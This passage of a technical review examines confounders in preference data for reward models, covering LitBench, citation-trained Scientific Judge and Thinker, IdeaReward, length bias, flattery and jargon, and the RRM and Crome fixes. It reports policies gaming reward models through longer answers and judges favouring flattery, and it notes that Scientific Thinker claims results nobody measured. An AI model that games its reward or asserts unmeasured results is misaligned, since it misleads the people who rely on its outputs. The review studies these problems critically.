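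Evidence from outside Reddit is weaker. For the published version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 prompts, and the paper's best Bradley-Terry model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Paid readers preferred the story the model ranked highest 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but a small margin for a choice between the top and bottom of a ranking.

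The same paper reports the reward model's accuracy on five other sets of writing comparisons. It was between 47% and 54% on four of them, which is close to guessing, and 67% on the fifth. Those comparisons mostly involve machine-written text and edited drafts, so they require a different kind of judgment, but the results still show that 78% accuracy on LitBench doesn't measure literary taste in general. Fein and colleagues also warn that humour, social dynamics and an author's reputation can affect the upvotes. Neither of their controls addresses these factors.

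### Later uses, and pairs from random assignment

Researchers now use LitBench to train and test reward models. *EnGRICH* (2026) does both with its generative reward models, and shows each test pair in both orders so that a preference for the first or second position can't affect the average. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives LitBench prompts to language models and instructs a generative reward model to choose which of the resulting stories would get more upvotes on Reddit. If the reward model has learned a shortcut from Reddit pairs, that shortcut will affect which language model appears more creative.

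Other collections draw on votes more broadly. *PrefPalette* (2025) contains about 6.8 million pairs of Reddit comments, 10,000 from each of 680 subreddits, and labels the comment with more upvotes as preferred. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes stories from r/WritingPrompts in a much larger collection. It groups by some confounders and adjusts statistically for others.

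*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) ranks answers by votes only against other answers to the same question, and sorts them into four levels. This alone does not correct for how long each answer has been up, the problem that led to the timestamp rule.

Random assignment gives a cleaner comparison than any of these rules. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses experiments by the website Upworthy, which assigned different headlines at random while keeping the article and image the same. So differences in clicks within a test reflect the wording and chance. Tan and colleagues tried to approximate this kind of experiment with pairs of tweets.

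The same work also tests models on pairs of short videos that a platform had inserted at random into people's feeds. The videos in each pair share a viewer and a day and are similar in length. In an ordinary feed, a recommendation algorithm determines who sees each video, partly based on an earlier estimate of its appeal. Two videos posted in the same minute can therefore have very different audiences, so matching them on date does not equalize their exposure.

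## What did matching citations by field and date teach a reward model?

Citation counts vary so much by field and age that a reward model trained on random pairs of papers could do well without judging the research. Tong and colleagues removed much of that shortcut by pairing only papers from the same field and from similar dates. They used the pairs to train Scientific Judge, a generative reward model that predicts which of two papers has more citations, and then used the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The judge clearly learned something that predicts citations within a field, but it is less clear how much of this is research quality and how much the matching helped.

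### From citation counts to pairs

The papers come from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Tong and colleagues found citation counts for 2.3 million of its papers and kept the 2.1 million published through 2024. ArXiv sorts papers into subcategories, such as computer vision or number theory, and both papers in a pair had to come from the same subcategory and a similar date. If c_hi is the higher citation count and c_lo the lower one, the researchers kept a pair only if

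c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo) / c_hi ≥ 0.3

Some invented examples show how the two conditions work together:

| Citations of the two papers | Gap | Gap as a share of the higher count | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 7 | 70% | No |
| 20 and 12 | 8 | 40% | Yes |
| 40 and 30 | 10 | 25% | No |
| 100 and 70 | 30 | 30% | Yes |

The first condition is stricter when the better-cited paper has up to 26 citations, and the second is stricter above that. Both are meant to drop pairs in which one paper could easily have more citations by luck.

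This left 720,341 pairs, and the same paper can appear in more than one pair. About 83% of the pairs are from physics, 10% from computer science and 4% from mathematics. The remaining 2% cover statistics, economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology and quantitative finance.

Matching makes each comparison fairer, but the 8-citation minimum is the same for every field. A paper with fewer than 8 citations can only be the losing paper in a pair. Few recent pairs can qualify in a field like algebra, where papers from 2024 average about two citations.

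The date matching was also fairly loose. In the main test, which used the same matching procedure as the training data, one pair of mathematics papers dates from January 22 and December 4, 2014. A ten-month difference matters little for papers more than a decade old, but more for recent ones. In the Scopus averages for AI, papers from 2022 have 12 more citations than papers from 2024, or about six per year of age, which is close to the minimum gap of eight.

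### How the judge learns

The judge receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, along with the current date. It writes its reasoning and then predicts which paper has more citations.

Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. For each pair, the judge writes eight answers. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it names the right paper and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes

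advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair teaches the judge nothing.

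This differs from Bradley-Terry training because the judge never scores papers individually, but in both methods the training signal doesn't depend on why the model prefers a paper. The judge's reward depends only on whether its answer matches the label, so reasoning about a paper's merits gets the same reward as reasoning about its authors' fame when both lead to the same answer.

### Results on new papers

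The largest judge built on Qwen3, a family of open language models, has 30 billion parameters. It picked the better-cited paper in 82.7% of the 1,000 pairs in the main test, which included no papers from training. It was right on 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period.

The judge saw each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and had to be right both times to score. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. In an earlier version of the study, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 7.0% to 72.1%. Since it started below the score for random guessing, much of that gain must have come from no longer choosing by position.

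The gains for stronger models are more informative. On the earlier version's main test of 728 pairs, the 30B model improved from 66.3% to 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model tested, scored 75.7%.

The test pairs were easier than the training pairs, because the minimum gaps were larger:

| Data | Number of pairs | What the two papers share | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 720,341 | Subcategory and similar date | 8 citations and 30% |
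| Main test | 1,000 | Subcategory and similar date | 32 citations and 50% |
| 2025 papers | 904 | First two subcategories and calendar month | 12 or 32 citations, depending on field, and 50% |
| Same faculty member | 541 | A faculty member, first two subcategories and quarter | 12 citations and 50% |
| Similar text | 245 | First two subcategories, year and similar title and abstract | 32 citations |
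| Biology preprints | 160 | Subdiscipline | 24 citations and 75% |

In the training data, a paper with 20 citations can be labelled better than one with 12, but all the tests exclude pairs this close. The 82.7% accuracy therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and the judge would probably do worse on a random pair of papers from the same field and year.

The judge may also be relying on its base model's earlier training text, which could have included discussion of well-known papers but not of new ones. When comparing Open3D, a software library for 3D data, with a method for processing 3D images, the judge wrote that Open3D had over 10,000 citations, a figure that an abstract wouldn't include.

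Tong and colleagues also tested the models on 194 pairs of papers published from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 base models were released, so memory of individual papers can't explain the results. On these pairs, training raised the 30B model's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% and a 4B model's from 68.6% to 80.4%.

### Review scores, online attention and biology

If the judge had learned about quality, it should also do well when the labels come from something other than citations. Tong and colleagues ran two such tests.

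For the first, they used review scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the earlier version of the study, training on citations raised the 30B model's accuracy on 611 pairs from 76.8% to 87.7%. Reviewers score a paper before it has had time to collect many citations, so this is evidence that the judge learned more than how citations accumulate. But the pairs were very easy, because the researchers removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by average rating in each year. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, a theoretical paper on neural networks for graphs was rated 10 and a paper on building a word list for Amharic was rated 0. The judge could get this pair right by recognising excellent research or by knowing which topics ICLR reviewers favour.

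The second test used 599 pairs of papers and their Altmetric scores, which measure how much attention a paper gets in news, social media, policy documents and patents. The judge's training carried over to these pairs too. This result is hard to interpret because fame attracts both citations and online attention, so a judge that had learned to recognise famous laboratories should do as well on this test as one that had learned to recognise good research.

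A further test again used citations as the label, but on 160 pairs of biology papers from bioRxiv, a preprint site that supplied no training data. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6% for the 30B judge and from 53.1% to 56.3% for the 4B judge. These gains are nine and five pairs, so they are weak evidence, even though the citation gaps were large.

The earlier version also tested transfer between fields by training judges only on computer science papers. This raised the 30B model's score on physics from 59.4% to 65.8%, but lowered its score on mathematics from 70.5% to 63.9%. When trained on all fields, it scored 78.7% on both. A larger model from an older family transferred much better, so some of what predicts citations in computer science evidently applies elsewhere. Comparing the two kinds of training doesn't show how much is lost by leaving out the other fields, because the judge trained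 only on computer science also had far fewer pairs.

### What can differ within a pair

Scientific Judge has access to the publication dates, so it can use any difference in age that the matching left. In one published example, it compared two papers from July 2025 and counted the seven-day difference in favour of the earlier one. In another, it wrongly chose a paper, partly because that paper had come out three months earlier.

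Showing the dates could also help, because a judge without them might infer a paper's age from its vocabulary and learn to favour old-sounding text. If the dates are shown, the judge can learn the effect of age from them instead, and researchers can then leave them out when comparing ideas. Tong and colleagues do leave them out at that stage, but they don't report testing whether the judge's preferences are then free of age effects.

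The papers' ages can't explain most of the judge's accuracy. Both papers in each 2025 pair came out in the same calendar month, and the judge did as well on those pairs as on the main test.

Topic is a bigger problem, because a subcategory can contain both fashionable and unfashionable topics. One test pair consists of Kimi k1.5, a report on training a large language model with reinforcement learning, and a paper that formally verifies a method for learning trajectories. The judge correctly chose Kimi, writing that it belonged to a trending area while the other paper was rigorous but specialised. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield", but favouring a trending area is a questionable way to judge research, even if it is the right way to predict citations.

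Citation counts also depend on the type of paper. Rasool and colleagues note that applied papers and benchmarks usually collect more citations than theoretical papers of comparable quality. The judge's reasoning in the Open3D example relied on a similar pattern, that researchers cite a software library whenever they use it.

A paper's text can reveal who wrote it, even without a list of authors. When the judge compared Google's report on Gemini 2.5 with a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents, it gave the Gemini report's "brand power" as a reason to choose it. The judge's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer, but it would be surprising if the name had played no part.

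*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 4.3 million papers, in which papers with longer abstracts tended to have more citations in almost all of more than 1,500 journals. Since papers in one journal mostly share a field, matching on field would not remove this pattern. Some abstracts may be longer because the paper has more to report, so length isn't necessarily a pure confounder, but a judge that rewards length will also reward padding.

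Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations. Under that definition, a topic's popularity and a laboratory's fame are legitimate clues, but they become confounders when someone uses the judge to decide which research is good. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) objects to using citations for this purpose at all, arguing that they reflect author and laboratory visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than quality.

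### Two stricter tests

The revised version of the study adds two tests that address some of these concerns by comparing papers whose authors or topics are more alike. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, compared with 11.9 points for both Qwen3 models on the papers from late 2025, so the judge keeps a good part of its advantage.

The first test has 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair are linked to the same computer science professor through CSRankings, a ranking of university departments. They were also published in the same quarter and share their first two arXiv subcategories. A judge that had only learned to favour papers from famous professors would therefore have no advantage on this test.

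However, a professor may publish one paper with a doctoral student and another with twenty researchers at a large AI company, and the second will probably start with more readers. The pairs of tweets that Tan and colleagues studied controlled for this better, since each pair came from a single account with a single set of followers. The CSRankings test also covers only computer science faculty, so it can't show how much the judge relies on who wrote a paper in physics, the field that supplied most of its training data.

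Some of the papers may also have appeared in the training data. The researchers removed papers that were in the pool for the main test, but they don't mention removing papers that were in the training pairs. If any of those remained, the judge could have learned during training that a particular paper usually wins.

The second test avoids that problem because its 245 pairs come from the main test's pool, which the researchers had kept out of training. They used an embedding model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The two papers in a pair had to share their first two subcategories and year, and their vectors needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 means the same direction. This excludes many comparisons between fashionable and obscure topics, but two papers with similar text can still differ in how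 famous their authors are.

The first test compares papers by the same professor, and the second compares papers on the same topic. Each controls for that one factor more tightly than the training data does. A judge could still use the topic in the first test or a recognisable product name in the second, and neither test controls for the length of the abstract. But a judge that relied entirely on professors' reputations would have failed the first test, and one that relied entirely on broad topics would have had little basis for choosing in the second.

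### The missing comparison

None of these results shows how much the matching itself contributed. Measuring that would require training the same base model twice on the same number of pairs, once with matched pairs and once with papers paired at random, then comparing the two judges on matched pairs that neither had seen. Neither version of the study does this. Tong and colleagues compare their judges only with untrained models and commercial ones.

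The comparison Tan and colleagues ran with tweets gives good reason to expect matching to help. But a large language model has already learned a lot about research before it is trained on any pairs, and the judge receives the publication dates, so it might learn to allow for some of the differences. This study can't show whether the benefit of matching is large or fairly small.

The stricter tests show that a judge trained on matched pairs also works on even more closely matched ones. They don't show that it needed matched training pairs to do so, because a judge trained on random pairs might have passed too, perhaps with a smaller gain.

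### Rewarding ideas with the judge

Tong and colleagues wanted a model that proposes good research as well as one that predicts citations, so they used the 4B judge to train Scientific Thinker.

The Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up. It does this eight times. The judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats five others gets 5/7. GRPO then makes the Thinker more likely to write the kinds of idea that win.

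The ideas in each group respond to the same paper and have no famous authors, and the prompt tells the judge to suppose that they are published at the same time. But the judge still has whatever it learned earlier from confounders such as fame. If it favours abstracts that sound as though they came from a well-known AI laboratory, the Thinker can learn to write them that way.

Another difficulty is that the Thinker has to write its idea as an ordinary abstract. In a published paper, a claim of better results normally rests on an experiment, but in one example the Thinker claims improvements in mathematics and programming that nobody had measured. The model did the same before training. Learning from real abstracts does little to teach a judge to mark down such claims, and the Thinker is not penalized for making them.

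In the earlier version of the study, three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided by majority vote which ideas were more promising. They chose the trained 30B Thinker's idea over the untrained version's for 81.5% of the seed papers. For seed papers published after those used in training, the figure was 83.0%.

Much of this improvement didn't depend on citations. The researchers also trained a Thinker with an ordinary 4B language model as the judge, which had never seen the citation pairs:

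| Judge used to train the 30B Thinker | Win rate, same period | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. The Thinker gained 31.5 points on papers from the same period, and 23 of those were available without any citation training. The citation pairs still made a clear difference, especially for later papers.

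The evaluation was narrow because the three language models received the same prompt as the reward model, which asks which idea would get more citations. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs in a test on published papers, but they may share some of the reward model's preferences. In one case Gemini preferred the trained Thinker's idea partly because it was "better-branded". Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

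### IdeaReward combines reviews and citations

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaReward*, published in November, tried to build a reward model for ideas with fewer of these problems. They trained it on 19,670 pairs, far fewer than Tong and colleagues used, but from several sources:

| Source | Pairs | How the better idea is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 8,697 | An accepted paper beats a rejected one from the same conference and research area |
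| Citations | 5,487 | The paper with more citations beats a similar one from the same period |
| Synthetic pairs | 5,486 | Several automatic rules, such as preferring an idea to a deliberately weakened version |

The citation pairs are more tightly matched than those for Scientific Judge. Both papers come from the same arXiv category and the same three-month window, and their text embeddings must be very similar. In the benchmark that Xin and colleagues built alongside the reward model, one paper in each pair must also have at least twice as many citations per day since publication as the other, and neither may cite the other.

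The bigger difference is that the reward model reads a card that a language model writes for each paper. The card gives the title, research question, motivation, method and plan for experiments but omits the results, so an idea no longer benefits from claiming results. For the benchmark and about half of the training pairs taken from papers, the language model also replaces the names of new methods and models with plain descriptions, so the reward model can't favor a paper for mentioning Gemini.

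The benchmark gives a useful outside test of Scientific Judge:

| Type of pair | Scientific Judge | GPT-5.5 | IdeaReward (Qwen version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 60.6% | 58.8% | 72.4% |
| Peer review | 51.6% | 58.0% | 67.8% |
| Human idea against machine-written idea | 20.0% | 79.0% | 98.0% |
| Two machine-written ideas | 52.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on these tests. Scientific Judge had the best result on citations among the 23 existing systems that Xin and colleagues tested in full, so its training did carry over. But its 60.6% accuracy on citations is far below its accuracy on Tong and colleagues' own tests. On peer review it was close to guessing, partly because these review pairs include much closer calls than the ICLR pairs from the top and bottom 10%.

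The results are consistent with the judge having relied on names, claimed results and broad differences in topic, all of which the benchmark removes or reduces. They don't prove it, because the unfamiliar format may also have lowered the judge's accuracy. Scientific Judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, and the cards describe work that hasn't been done yet.

The last row matters most for Scientific Thinker, because the judge compares machine-written ideas when it serves as the reward model. The judge agreed with human experts on only 52% of these pairs, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. With only 50 pairs, the judge's true accuracy could easily be ten points higher, but that would still be well below GPT-5.5's. On this evidence, general-purpose models judge machine-written ideas better than a model trained on citation pairs does. This makes the language models' evaluation of the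 Thinker somewhat more credible and the Thinker's reward somewhat less credible.

IdeaReward has an advantage on its own benchmark because its training pairs come from similar sources and have the same format. Its near-perfect score at comparing human ideas with machine-written ones could also reflect a preference for human writing, since many of its synthetic pairs label the human idea as better. To test this, Xin and colleagues collected 60 pairs in which the machine-written idea was better. IdeaReward was right for 76.7% of them, so it doesn't simply prefer human writing. They also checked whether longer cards tended to win. Choosing the longer card was right about half the time for both reviews and citations.

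Anonymous cards can still reveal something about a paper's origin. In one example from the benchmark, the card for a paper with 503 citations describes a plan to train models with up to 32 billion parameters, while the card for a paper with seven citations describes training models of about one billion parameters on a single graphics processor. A reward model could learn to favor expensive experiments, which often indicate a large laboratory. Like Tong and colleagues, Xin and colleagues did not train a version on unmatched pairs, so their results don't isolate the benefit of tighter matching either.

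## What still confounds two answers to the same prompt?

Two answers to one prompt share a topic, and annotators read both, so neither gets more exposure. This removes the largest confounders in vote and citation counts. But the answers can still differ in length, formatting, use of references, tone and the model that wrote them, and any of these can sway an annotator. A reward model can also detect most of these features more easily than it can check whether an answer is true.

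It isn't always clear which of these features are confounders. For example, a longer answer may contain more information or only padding, and the labels don't show which of the two the annotators liked.

### Length

Developers noticed early on that RLHF makes a chatbot's answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained a reward model and then a policy for each of three sets of pairs: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), StackExchange answers with upvotes as labels, and machine-written dialogue (RLCD). With the WebGPT pairs, RLHF increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

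The researchers then grouped answers from before and after RLHF by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the rewards within each group. Higher rewards within a group would mean the policy had learned to write better answers of about the same length. Such improvements made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange, where the answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

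Another experiment replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models simulating human judges preferred the policy trained with this rule to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. On the other two datasets, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model.

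The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer than those of the policy with the length rule. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have helped. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to make them longer.

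The reward models strongly favoured long answers, although the pairs favoured them only slightly. The researchers tried to fix this by balancing the pairs for length, as Fein and colleagues later did for LitBench. The correlations in the table are between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Pairs | Accuracy of picking the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
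|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| StackExchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing. This suggests that the original had learned little besides length, although balancing also left fewer pairs to learn from. Balancing worked much better on StackExchange, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time.

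On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, possibly because a few easy pairs dominate training. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predicted preferences stayed close to 50% on most training pairs. When the models were confident, they usually chose the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes came from doing so. A reward model that hasn't yet learned to detect quality will rely on easier features such as length.

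In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) changed how the reward model was trained but kept the same pairs. They trained a large and a small reward model together, using their combined output to predict each label. The small model learned faster, and noise in its input obscured the meaning of the text but not its length. Once the small model accounts for the effect of length, learning that effect in the large model improves the combined prediction less. The researchers then discarded the small model and used the large one for RLHF.

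On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. One policy's answers were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model, and human judges preferred them about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. The small model isn't restricted to learning length, so it may also learn other simple patterns, including some that indicate quality.

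### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

A later paper, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), studied length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then rewrite the results to take that feature back out. Any rewrite can leave other traces, so they compared the two rewrites with each other, since both would contain traces of GPT-4o's editing. For each feature, people judged 100 such pairs, with three judgments per pair.

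They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference pairs. Averaged across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs. So whether a strong preference for a feature is an error depends on what people prefer when little else differs.

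The general-purpose language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers also examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The second imbalance is small, but evidently large enough for a reward model to learn from. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

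The annotators of the training data may have rewarded jargon without liking it. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with expert knowledge, so an annotator who rewards the knowledge also rewards the terms. GPT-4o's rewrites added the terms without the knowledge. A reward model trained only on answers where the two appear together has little basis for distinguishing them, so jargon can become a confounder even if every annotator judged well.

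### Citations and the model that wrote the answer

Many chatbots now cite sources, which gives annotators something else to react to. Hou, Daumé and colleagues studied two collections of answers to scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026). SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons by researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169. The annotators could open the cited sources.

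The study used a regression to estimate each feature's effect while holding the others fixed. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer in that feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
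| More mismatches between citations and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | Not significant |

People in both SciArena and ResearchQA preferred answers with varied sources but fewer citations. These effects are small in SciArena and come from few pairs in ResearchQA. Length had the largest effect in one collection and no clear effect in the other, so a correction for length that suits one set of answers could be wrong for another.

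The model that wrote an answer may explain part of this difference. SciArena compares 23 models, and the regression gives each model its own baseline. Without these baselines, if a strong model also cites many different papers, the effect of its accuracy could look like an effect of citing many papers. Ranking the models by baseline gives nearly the same order as SciArena's own leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

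All the ResearchQA pairs compare GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression for them doesn't control for which model wrote each answer. If one of the two writes longer and more accurate answers, some of the 21.4 points credited to length are due to accuracy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the two collections differ because of their annotators, procedures and answers, and they stress that all their estimates are correlations.

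If the preferred answers mostly come from one model and the rejected ones from another, a reward model can learn to predict the label from any phrasing typical of the first model. RLCD is an extreme case because it generates the two answers with different instructions, for example by asking for unhelpful output to get the rejected one. Any trace of the instruction in an answer then predicts its label. Taking both answers from the same model with the same instructions avoids this.

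Developers often use language models instead of human annotators, but citations affect the models' judgements differently. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models. In SciArena, all four favoured varied sources more strongly than people did (5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8). Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, penalised a larger number of citations by 12.8 points. In ResearchQA, the other three favoured longer answers by 5.9 to 11.2 points, while Skywork-Critic showed no significant preference for length.

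None of the four judges could open the cited sources, but the reference list still affected their choices. Replacing the publication years or scrambling the titles in one answer's list lowered that answer's chance of winning by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years lowered it more than impossible future years did, so the detection of impossible dates can't fully explain the effect.

### Adding answers to other prompts

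The most direct way to break the link between a feature and the label is to add pairs in which the feature doesn't predict the winner. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* without having to name the features. For some pairs, they gave up matching on topic and compared an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The answer to the prompt is always labeled the winner, even if annotators originally rejected it, because it at least addresses the question.

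In the original data, the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of pairs. Suppose that a random preferred answer is also longer than a random rejected answer to another prompt 60% of the time. The new pairs then come in four kinds:

| Winner, written for this prompt | Loser, written for another prompt | Chance that the winner is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | Preferred answer | 50% |
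| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 60% |
| Rejected answer | Preferred answer | 40% |
| Rejected answer | Rejected answer | 50% |

With equal numbers of each kind, the longer answer wins exactly half the time. The same is true of bold text, emojis, a stock opening phrase or anything else a reader can detect without knowing the prompt, so the developer doesn't need a list of possible confounders.

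Liu and colleagues also paired two answers to other prompts and labelled the pair a tie. Each original pair can yield eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. Most of these are too easy to teach the model much, so the researchers took a random half of the new pairs, ran an ordinary reward model on them, and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

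Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version a year earlier, using only the third kind of pair in the table. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 and slightly raised accuracy, whereas balancing had lowered it.

The new pairs raised the RRM reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suspect that features such as format matter less in mathematics and programming, where answers are either right or wrong.

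The effect on policies was larger. With the new reward model, the policy's answers were 29% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3% in the same comparison, so correcting for length alone would have produced about three-quarters of the gain. Without the ties, the policy still reached 51.7%, so they contributed little.

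As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, RRM treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant to quality. But clear writing makes an answer better whatever the prompt. In the pairs RRM adds, a clear answer to the wrong question loses to a muddled answer to the right one, and two off-topic answers tie even if one is much better written. The model can therefore learn to value clarity only from the original pairs.

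RRM also can't do much about features that depend on the prompt. Flattery often means agreeing with an opinion the user has just expressed, which an answer borrowed from another prompt can't do. The new pairs therefore contain no off-topic answers that are rejected despite flattering the user.

RRM always labels an answer to the prompt as better than an answer to a different prompt, which is questionable for dangerous requests. If someone asks how to hurt people, the rejected answer may help them do it, and RRM would still label it as better than a harmless answer about cooking. Safety accuracy still rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in the original experiment. In a later replication with different training data, it fell from 77.5% to 74.7% for a reward model built on the same base model.

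### Editing one attribute at a time

That replication comes from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Their own method, Crome, pairs on-topic answers that differ in one aspect of quality. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to the prompt good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels the version that is stronger on that attribute as the better answer.

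An edit can rarely change only one thing. A clearer answer may also be longer, and then the new pairs would again teach the reward model that longer is better. To counter this, Crome shows some of the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither is now a good answer, so a difference in length should no longer earn any reward. The loss for a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

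When each of two answers is preferred half the time, the reward model's average logistic loss is lowest, at 0.69, if their rewards are equal. The loss rises to 0.81 if the rewards differ by 1 and to 1.55 if they differ by 3.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, RRM and Crome on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. These are the average accuracies for reward models that read both answers together:

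| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

With the largest model, most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, where it was 12.4 points better, and from reasoning. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. But with Qwen2.5-7B, it was about 3 points worse than RRM on hard chat questions.

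Some of the gain probably comes from the language model that does the editing, since its choices add new information about what makes an answer good. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did the editing instead, Crome's lead over RRM with Gemma-2-9B shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. RRM doesn't use an editing model because it only rearranges existing answers.

The paper also proves that edited pairs let a reward model find the true causes of quality. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that a change in quality never causes a change in features such as length. The second assumption fails in the paper's own example, where making an answer clearer also changes its length, so the case for Crome rests mainly on the experiments.

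Bharadwaj and colleagues used edits to add an unwanted feature instead of changing a desirable one. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and left the preferred answer unchanged. This lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon.

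Disagreement increased for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training against these features moved them further from people's preferences. In the new pairs, the answer with the feature is always the rejected one. This trains a reward model to penalise the feature, when the aim may only be to stop the model from rewarding it.

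Another weakness of these pairs is that GPT-4o has edited every losing answer and none of the winning ones, so a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o's editing and mark it down. The researchers avoided this problem in their tests by comparing two rewrites, but not in the training pairs. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, to limit side effects.

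### Who judges the answers

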